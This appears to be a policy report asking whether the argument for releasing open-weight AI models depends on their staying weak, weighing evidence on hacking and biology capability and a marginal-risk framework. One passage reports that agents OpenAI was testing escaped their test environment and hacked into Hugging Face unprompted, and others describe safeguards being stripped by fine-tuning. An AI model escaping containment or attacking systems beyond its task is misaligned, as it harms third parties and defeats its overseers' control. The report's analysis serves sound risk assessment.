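# Does the case for open AI models depend on the models staying weak?

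## The case for open models and rules on use, and the question it raises

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets the weights, and for the leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After that, anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A company that has trained a model can keep the weights private or publish them, and people in the field disagree about which it should do and whether the law should regulate that choice.

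Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants powerful models to be released openly. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, agrees. Both hold that the law should regulate how people use AI but not how they build models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of more caution. Anthropic makes the Claude models and does not publish their weights.

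According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had put online for anyone to download, poses a major cyberattack risk. On 22 November, LeCun accused Amodei of hyping dangers to get open models outlawed, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026). Amodei had said in July, though, that Anthropic never advocated a ban.

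### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's own website, app or API (a channel through which other people's software sends requests to the model). Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, or train them a little further for a particular job, but keep the weights on their own machines. A few groups publish the training data and code along with the weights, and only their models are open source in the strict sense. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models, which many people call open source, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code. LeCun and Ng use "open source" loosely, to include open-weight models.

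With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor use, withdraw access and patch the model. Anthropic, for example, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. Developers can withdraw access by shutting the accounts of people who break the rules or by refusing whole groups of users. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in 2023 that developers in China could not use ChatGPT (*Open Hearing*, 2024). In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how Microsoft quickly fixed a closed image model after people used it to make nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. They add that an open model cannot be fixed this way, because a malicious user who has the model can remove the guardrails.

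Publishing the weights gives up all three. The model now runs on hardware that the developer does not see. Fine-tuning can undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests, and researchers have found this surprisingly easy to do. The developer also cannot recall the model. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which makes the model much harder for casual users to get, but the copies that people have already made remain. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes weights, acknowledges the problem in a December 2026 policy. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the safety filters on DeepSeek's own service are not included with the weights, so the company now tests models without those filters before it decides on release.

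The developer's loss of control also makes open weights useful to others. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to anyone else, and a researcher can study its internal workings.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

Use-level rules bind whoever applies AI to a purpose, while model-level rules bind a model's developer because of what the model can do or how the developer trained it. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, written while the Act was still a draft, Ng (2023) favored its use-level rules. He praised the Act for assessing the risk of using software to sort job applications and requiring measures against that risk. He objected to its reporting requirements for companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build their products.

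Ng objects to model-level duties because they can apply before anybody has used the model for anything. In his terms, a model that only a company's own engineers have tested is a technology, and it becomes an application when somebody builds it into, say, a tool for medical diagnosis. He argued in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for a Senate forum in 2023, that a regulator can tell what outcomes to want and what to forbid only once there is an application. He compared models with electric motors, which go into both blenders and cars. He was especially critical of rules that pick out models by the amount of computation used to train them, as a 2023 White House order did.

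A developer that publishes a model's weights and does nothing further has no duties under use-level rules alone, because it has not put the model to any regulated purpose. It may still have to test the model, report on it or withhold the weights if there are model-level rules.

### Misuse and loss of control

People who worry about powerful models worry about two things. One is misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example that is already common, in which people ask offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, for sexual images of real people who haven't consented, and the software makes them.

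Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a hypothesised scenario, distinct from everyday cases in which a model does something its developer did not want. They name three conditions for it. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

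The closest publicly known event falls between the everyday cases and the full scenario. In the summer of 2026, agents (models that take actions on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, as Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* recounts. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. This was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI traced the attack to its agents and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. But it illustrates the first half of the definition, and it shows that this kind of trouble can happen without a developer publishing anything.

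Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since a person might deliberately instruct a system to escape control, but they require different work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of research goals, covers them under separate headings. For misuse of open-weight models, it recommends, among other things, that testers retrain a model to be harmful before its release and test how harmful it becomes. For loss of control, it recommends checking whether the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems are trustworthy.

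### The argument in numbered premises

Neither LeCun nor Ng set his view out as a formal argument. But from 2023 on they made the same few claims in testimony, letters and interviews, and the claims fit together like this:

1. Open release spreads the benefits of AI and keeps power over it out of the hands of a few companies.
2. Harm from AI arises in particular uses of it.
3. Existing models are not dangerous enough for their release to bring about a catastrophe.

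Therefore the law should restrict harmful uses and leave people free to build and release models.

On the first premise, LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the Senate that open release gives businesses and researchers tools they could not build themselves, and lets more people find and fix a model's weaknesses. He cares more about the concentration of power. He expects people to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, and he told TIME in January 2024 that no single company could serve the world's variety of languages, cultures and values, any more than one company could have written Wikipedia. In a post that The Decoder reported in 2023, he said he was deeply worried that a handful of American and Chinese firms would control all these assistants. Ng added that barriers to open models would make it harder for other countries to catch up with the United States.

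The second premise is Ng's distinction between technology and application. LeCun made a similar distinction at the same Senate hearing, saying that the models released so far are basic infrastructure and are not much use until somebody customises them for a particular job. He accepts regulation of products, but in October 2023 he called regulation of research and development "incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's summary of his Financial Times interview.

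LeCun based the third premise on his view that language models chiefly lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. Current systems are "really not that smart", he told TIME. He argued that they would give someone trying to make a bioweapon roughly what a Google search already turns up. In Gizmodo's paraphrase of the Financial Times interview, he compared regulating AI at this stage to regulating jet airlines before they were invented. He was arguing against the risk of catastrophe, and he conceded in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative* that people would abuse Llama 2, the model Meta had just given away. Ng argued similarly in his Senate statement that the difficulty in making a bioweapon lies in the laboratory work rather than in getting advice. He also multiplied three guessed probabilities to estimate the chance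 of an AI system turning on humanity at one in ten million over a century. He offered that figure to illustrate the method, but said he believed the risk was vanishingly small.

The numbered version simplifies what LeCun and Ng said. Neither wanted AI to go unregulated. LeCun told the Senate that open sourcing does not mean every model "can or should be open sourced", and he welcomed government standards for transparency and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). Ng asked for mandatory disclosure by platforms with very many users.

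The third premise is the one under examination here. LeCun and Ng mostly spoke about the models of their day, and defenders of open release still focus on current models. For example, the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from November 2026, says that the greater risk "right now" comes from restriction. But a law that leaves model-building unrestricted also applies to the models built next year and the year after. To support the conclusion, the premise must therefore be that openly released models will not soon be able to cause or enable catastrophic harm. This report calls that the weak-model premise. "Cause" covers loss of control, and "enable" covers misuse.

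LeCun acknowledged the gap when he told TIME that "future systems are a different story". But he defended open release for those systems too, arguing that fast and open progress would keep well-meaning people ahead of the rest. His case may therefore not need the premise that models are weak. Whether it does is partly a question of what "depends" means.

### Two senses of "depends"

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to let people swim in a lake without a lifeguard. Supporters say the water is waist-deep everywhere, so nobody will drown. They also say children whose parents cannot afford the swimming pool would get to swim. Then a surveyor finds a channel four metres deep.

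Supporters have to drop the claim about drowning, which is now false. The claim about the children is as true as before, but it no longer settles the matter. While the lake was shallow, a benefit to poorer families was reason enough to open it, because there was little reason not to. Now that there is a deep channel, the council has to weigh that benefit against the chance that somebody drowns. It might still open the lake, or open only the shallow end, or hire a lifeguard after all.

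Both claims depended on the water being shallow. In deep water, the claim about drowning would be false, and the claim about the children would still be true but no longer enough to support the conclusion. Another argument might not depend on the depth at all. If closing the lake would only send the same swimmers to a river more dangerous than the channel, that could be a good reason to open the lake however deep it is.

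The arguments for open models need the same sorting, and different evidence bears on each kind. LeCun's remark that a would-be bioweapon maker gets no more help from a model than from Google is true only if models are weak. One model that gives substantially more help than a search engine would refute it. No test of what a model can do will refute his argument that a variety of cultures needs a variety of AI assistants, but if models become dangerous, that argument must be weighed against the harm that open release would add.

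## LeCun's view of language models and how it has held up

The weak-model premise is a claim about what language models can do, so people can test it. LeCun is its best-known defender, and he has spent years explaining why he doubts these models. His admirers and his critics tend to run together four things that he says:

1. Language models are weak now.
2. Scaling them up (training larger ones on more data) will not produce human-level intelligence.
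3. More capable systems will need a different architecture, or basic design.
4. Progress will be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes as they go.

Someone could believe that language models will never match humans and still think the current ones can do serious damage, or could expect scaling to reach human level in twenty years and think today's models are harmless.

LeCun has softened his view of how weak the models are. In January 2024 he told TIME that they "can't invent new things" and more or less repeat their public training data. In 2026, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, he called them useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* also quotes him telling Wired that they were becoming "really good at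 generating code".

LeCun has not changed his mind about where language models lead. He called them a "dead end" for reaching human-level AI in Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025), and he said much the same at VivaTech. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI, a start-up that has raised $1.03 billion to build a different kind of system. He therefore has a financial interest in the failure of language models, much as Amodei has one in closed models. That is a reason to check his arguments closely, though it doesn't make them wrong.

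### Why he expects them to fall short

His main reason is that text holds little of what people know. He did a sum for TIME to show this. Developers trained a large model of that time on about 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At two bytes each, that makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second:

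16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has therefore taken in more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as the model has through text.

TIME's interviewer objected that the text contains the history of human knowledge, while the child's eyes deliver only basic facts about a three-dimensional world. LeCun replied that people never write down most of what they know. He said they learn it as infants, before they can speak, and he calls it common sense.

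LeCun may be right about common sense, but the byte comparison is weak evidence for his view, because a byte of vision can contain far less useful information than a byte of text. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in more than a gigabyte of visual data and learns almost nothing.

If language models learn little beyond what people have written, they should do best in fields where nearly all the knowledge is written down. Hacking is such a field, since it relies on code, manuals and published reports of software flaws. Growing a virus depends much more on hands-on skill. So even if LeCun is right about what language models lack, they could become dangerous at hacking well before they do at biology.

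He also thinks the models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person or animal predict what an action will do. Without one, he argues, a system cannot properly plan, because planning means predicting where several courses of action would lead before choosing one. He told TIME that language models can plan only the kinds of things covered in their training, and that they have nothing like the working memory of humans and animals. He wants to replace them with systems that learn how the world works from video.

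### Whether errors compound

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that mistakes must therefore pile up. Let *e* be the chance that any one token takes the answer off course, and suppose that an answer which has gone off course never comes back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct only if every token is:

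P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, the model gets a 100-token answer right about 37% of the time. At 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, that drops to about 0.004%, or one answer in 23,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are independent, and they may not be. Suppose a model gets every token wrong in one answer out of a hundred and makes no errors in the other 99. If the answers are equally long, its error rate per token is still 1%, but 99% of its answers are correct, however long they are.

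The formula also assumes that errors are never repaired. Programmers run their code, see it fail and fix it, and models can now do this too. If a model catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors, its effective error rate falls to *e*(1 − *c*). With *e* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.9, the effective rate is 0.001, and the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without an unrepaired error rises from 0.004% to 37%. With *c* = 0.99, the chance is about 90%.

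LeCun's worry did fit the evidence of early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that agents often had more trouble stringing together a long series of actions than with the single steps. But the formula implies no fixed limit on length. If developers halve the error rate, the model can go about twice as far with the same chance of success. LeCun would need a separate reason why the error rate must stop falling.

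Sceptics can reply that the improvement came from outside the language model. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, and less to scaling. If he is right, that supports LeCun's doubts about scaling, but it does little to reduce the risk from hackers, because anyone who downloads a model can attach the same tools to it.

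### Which claim the case for open models needs

LeCun's view that language models are not a path to human-level AI does not show that they will stay too weak to do great harm, because a system only has to be good at one harmful thing. A model could lack common sense, fail to understand a film and be useless as an office assistant, and still be able to break into a hospital's network.

LeCun's claim about architecture doesn't settle whether to publish model weights either. If he is right that more capable systems need a different design, somebody may build them, and his own company is trying to. Developers would then have to decide again whether to publish the weights, for systems that he expects to be much more capable. His view of architecture affects when that decision comes up and for which models.

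The remaining claims are that models are weak now and that progress is gradual. If both are true, people can release this year's model without much fear and reconsider next year.

In his favourite comparison, LeCun assumes that language models are weak. At VivaTech he likened them to the printing press, which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist. He argued that both technologies spread knowledge but do not generate it, and that anyone who blocks them out of fear is a "medieval obscurantist". In his post of 22 November 2026 he compared Amodei's warnings with an Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic. NDTV notes that the history is more complicated. Printers were already producing Arabic books in Aleppo in 1706, the sultan authorised a press in the capital in 1727, and historians doubt some accounts of the earlier bans.

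The history matters less than whether a language model is like a printing press. If it only passes on what people have already written, it adds little to what a library offers, and restricting it does look like censorship. But an agent, unlike a book, can carry out the steps of an attack itself, and the person who starts it may not need to understand them.

There is now also evidence that models can discover new things. In late 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption that researchers hope will withstand quantum computers, and said that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical line of attack. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* quotes Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography researcher who saw the work before publication, as writing that the result "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude".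 Nobody can use the attack against real systems today, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat what is already public.

### What the strongest models can do

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of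 what its tasks could measure.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few harder ones to test its limit. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are scored automatically, that they involve no other agents, and that mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative.

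Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Mythos Preview's horizon falls to about 4 hours if the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

The figures are much lower inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models complete real research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam used these data to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster, which explains some of the gap but can't explain all of it.

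Two other tests from late 2026 fit Naam's reading. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included longer and more open-ended tasks than before. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

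This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that language models are still far from human-level intelligence, but weaker evidence that they are harmless. The models do worst where success is a matter of judgement and best where a computer can check the result, because developers can then let a model practise millions of times and reward success. Hacking is mostly checkable, since an attack either gets into the system or doesn't. Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to an employer, who wants the job done properly the first time.

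The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, directly tests how well AI models can hack. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. By July 2026, four publicly available closed models had completed the attack, and the best succeeded six or seven times in ten, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

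An attempt in this test can run to 100 million tokens. If every token carried an independent 1% chance of ruining the attempt, as in LeCun's formula, no model would ever finish. The test shows that the best models can take over a poorly defended network from start to finish. But it has a serious limit, because nobody defends the network during the attack, so it doesn't show how the models would do against an active security team.

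On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for models with dangerous abilities. Under the April 2025 edition of the framework, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

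LeCun might answer that AI companies like to make their products sound dangerous. OpenAI did rate its own model, so the rating should count for less than an outside test. But UK AISI's results support the rating, and OpenAI acted on it by limiting the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A developer that published the weights could not enforce either restriction for long.

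The evidence from biology supports LeCun much better. He told TIME that a study by the research institute RAND had found that the systems of the time gave no extra help to people who wanted recipes for bioweapons. In a later randomised trial with 153 novices, those who had language models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better at laboratory work than those who had only the internet. This result fits Ng's argument that the laboratory work is the hard part.

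The trial doesn't settle the matter for current models. With only 153 people, it could easily have missed a modest effect, and developers have replaced the models several times since. It also didn't test trained biologists, who may gain more from good advice because they already have laboratory skills. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to exist. For biology, then, the best test so far is consistent with the claim that models are weak, but it is more than a year old.

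### How soon open models catch up

The strongest models are closed, but the premise that models will stay weak concerns open ones. If open models were ten years behind, supporters of open models could accept every claim about GPT-6 Astra and still say that openly released models will not be dangerous soon.

Open models are months behind the leading American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* recounts that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, alarmed Silicon Valley when it came out in July 2026 by approaching the performance of those models at a fraction of the cost. Several groups have since measured the gap in different ways.

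UK AISI looked for the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one on hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate alongside a similar one by Epoch AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general benchmarks. For each open model, he counted the days from when the first closed model with at least the same score was released to when the open model's weights were published.

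| What the comparison covers | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| 70 separate hacking tasks | UK AISI, in The Decoder | 4 to 5 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | UK AISI, in The Decoder | about 7 months |
| METR time horizons | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate | Tom's Hardware | about 4 months |
| General benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Raschka | 64 days |
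| General benchmarks, Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Raschka | 175 days |

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. On hacking it has narrowed, since UK AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025. Raschka's series, which goes back to 2024, shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. The lag also grows until a better open model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on 4 November to 93 days behind by 3 December. Companies test their models privately before release, so the gap to the best model in existence is probably larger than any of these figures.

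Stating the lag in months can also make open models sound more capable than they are. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for progress. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did not gain it in any.

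On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and it finished once in ten attempts. An employer would consider that unreliable, but if the true success rate is one in ten, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A watchful defender might notice the failed attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

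Few people can run such a model at home. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and Tom's Hardware reports that running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 processors. According to Mozilla's figures, open models that fit on a single server score well below the best ones. These hardware requirements keep the most capable open models away from a bored teenager, but probably not from a government or a well-funded criminal group that can rent the machines.

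Moonshot evidently thinks hacking ability can do harm. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It published the weights eleven days later. How well the reduction holds up depends on whether others can train the ability back in.

### Whether progress is gradual enough

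LeCun could also answer that people will see trouble coming. He told TIME that building powerful AI would be a long, arduous process of adding abilities and guardrails together, and called it preposterous to imagine that somebody will switch on a giant computer that takes over the world a minute later. At VivaTech, he gave the example of email, which brought spam and scams that people learned to deal with.

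He is right that nothing so sudden has happened. METR's horizons rose over years, through many models, and anyone could follow them. But a steady rise can still be fast, and there are signs that this one has sped up. METR spent from August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

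That estimate is uncertain. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

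However fast models improve, gradual progress helps only if people can act on what they learn. A developer that has published a model's weights can be more careful with the next model, but it cannot recall the last one. Email providers, by contrast, could keep improving their spam filters because the mail kept passing through their servers.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to see what the best closed models can do and fix their systems before anyone can download something similar. UK AISI worries that this period is getting shorter. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open models match its hacking ability four to seven months later, they will do so between January and April 2027. This projection is rough, and Kimi K3's failure on the hardest exploits suggests that it could take longer. But anyone who applies the weak-model premise of "not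 soon" to hacking has to explain why a gap that has recently been months should now become years.

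## When the benefits of open release outweigh the added risk

Publishing an open model may still be the right choice even if it can do real harm. The harm could be small next to the benefits, or most of it might happen anyway because criminals have other tools. Judging this requires separating the harm that a release adds from the harm that would occur without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call the added harm marginal risk.

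### The marginal-risk framework

The paper has 25 authors, from universities, nonprofits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models. They ask what people can do with an open model that they could not already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that gives out facts about viruses adds no risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

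The framework has six steps, and an analyst goes through them for one kind of misuse at a time. Kapoor and colleagues did this for faked sexual images of real people:

1. **Threat.** Name the harm, who would do it and with what resources. Here, individuals or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
2. **Existing risk.** Find out how much of the harm happens without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and an earlier Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
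3. **Existing defences.** List what already limits the harm. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between them.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Look for what open models change. Users can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the tuned version, people with no technical skill can use it.
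5. **Ease of defence.** Ask whether new defences could make up for the change. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can get rid of them, but hosting sites can crack down on versions made for this purpose.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** Write down what could make the answer wrong. For example, better safeguards on future models would not stop people from misusing the ones already released.

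They concluded that open models add considerable risk of this kind and that defending against it is hard.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite result for software that automatically searches for security flaws. They judged the marginal risk low because they knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model, hackers already had automated tools, and defenders could use the models too. They said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The second assumption needs checking again now that an open model has taken over a simulated company network by itself. The result also doesn't cover all hacking. Kapoor and colleagues say that writing malware, for instance, needs its own analysis.

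Kapoor and colleagues used the same six steps to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, such as bioweapons, disinformation or voice-cloning scams. They found six of the seven incomplete. They say only that these studies do not, on their own, show that open models add risk, which doesn't mean that the risk is low.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, went further in their essay for Princeton Engineering, where they called panic about open release "unwarranted". But they were writing in 2024, about models such as Llama 2. They expected the gap between open and closed models to narrow considerably, and they wanted people to keep re-evaluating the risks.

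The framework has some acknowledged gaps. It doesn't cover loss of control, because a footnote sets aside scenarios in which AI takes over. It also covers only known kinds of misuse, and it gives no method for weighing the benefits of a release against the risk. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model needs such a method.

### The break-even probability

A simple version takes three quantities. Let *V* be the benefit that a release adds, in dollars, after subtracting everyday harms such as faked images. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which the release raises the probability of a catastrophe, and let *L* be the loss if the catastrophe happens. Release is worth it if

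*V* > Δ*p* × *L*

The right-hand side is the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $100, for example, costs $1 on average.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose *V* is $10 billion and *L* is $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year. The two sides are equal when Δ*p* = *V*/*L* = 0.1%.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that releasing a model's weights would bring $10 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Ana thinks the release would raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, an expected loss of $100 million. She releases the weights, expecting a net gain of $9.9 billion. Ben thinks the increase would be 1 percentage point. His expected loss is $100 billion, ten times the benefit, so he keeps the weights private.

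Ana and Ben value openness equally, but their estimates of Δ*p* differ by a factor of a thousand. Telling them more about the benefits of openness probably won't make them agree, because *V* would have to grow more than tenfold before Ben published the model and fall to less than a hundredth of its current value before Ana held it back.

Nobody has good figures for *V*. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also found few studies and turned to related fields. They cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and an econometric estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Those figures cover whole fields built up over decades, so they are little help in estimating the value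 of one model. Some benefits, such as preventing a few companies from holding most of the power, have no obvious price. Someone who thinks *V* is $1 trillion can accept a Δ*p* of up to 10%, but has to justify the $1 trillion.

Open release has benefits whatever a model can do, but the model's strength affects whether they outweigh the risk, mainly through Δ*p*. If a model is too weak to contribute to a catastrophe, Δ*p* is practically zero, and any benefit is enough to justify release. Supporters of open models then don't need to know how large *V* is. Stronger models are more useful, so *V* will probably rise along with Δ*p*, but it may not rise as fast. Suppose a new model triples *V* to $30 billion and raises Δ*p* from Ana's figure to Ben's. The expected loss is then a thousand times as large, and release no longer makes sense.

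Δ*p* has to be an absolute increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, if a model doubles the risk of an attack, we need to know the original risk to work out how much the model adds.

### Why permanence matters

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot recall an open one. Concordia AI, an AI safety group, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3.

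Users can lose access to a closed model quickly, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with more safeguards (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). Supporters of open models can fairly say that this is what they fear about closed ones, but Anthropic could also have kept Fable 5 off if it had turned out to be dangerous.

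For an open release, Δ*p* has to cover everything that people do with the model for as long as copies exist. Suppose, using the invented figures again, that a model adds only 0.01% to the probability of catastrophe on the day it comes out. The expected loss is $1 billion, against a benefit of $10 billion. Two years later, somebody finds a better way to train it for hacking, and the added probability rises to 0.3%. The expected loss is now $30 billion. At that point a company could withdraw a closed model and keep most of the benefits the model had already produced, but it could not recall published weights.

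After an open model is released, users can train away its safeguards, teach it skills the developer left out, connect it to new tools or give it documents that were not in its training data. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers judge an open model by the greatest capabilities a well-resourced group could get from its weights. They would set a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones.

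Few people have the money and skill to retrain a leading model, but Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download.

So the weak-model premise has to be true of both the model the developer tested and whatever people can later build from it, including with methods nobody has invented yet. Even a developer that retrains its model to be harmful before release, as the Singapore Consensus recommends, can try only the methods it knows about.

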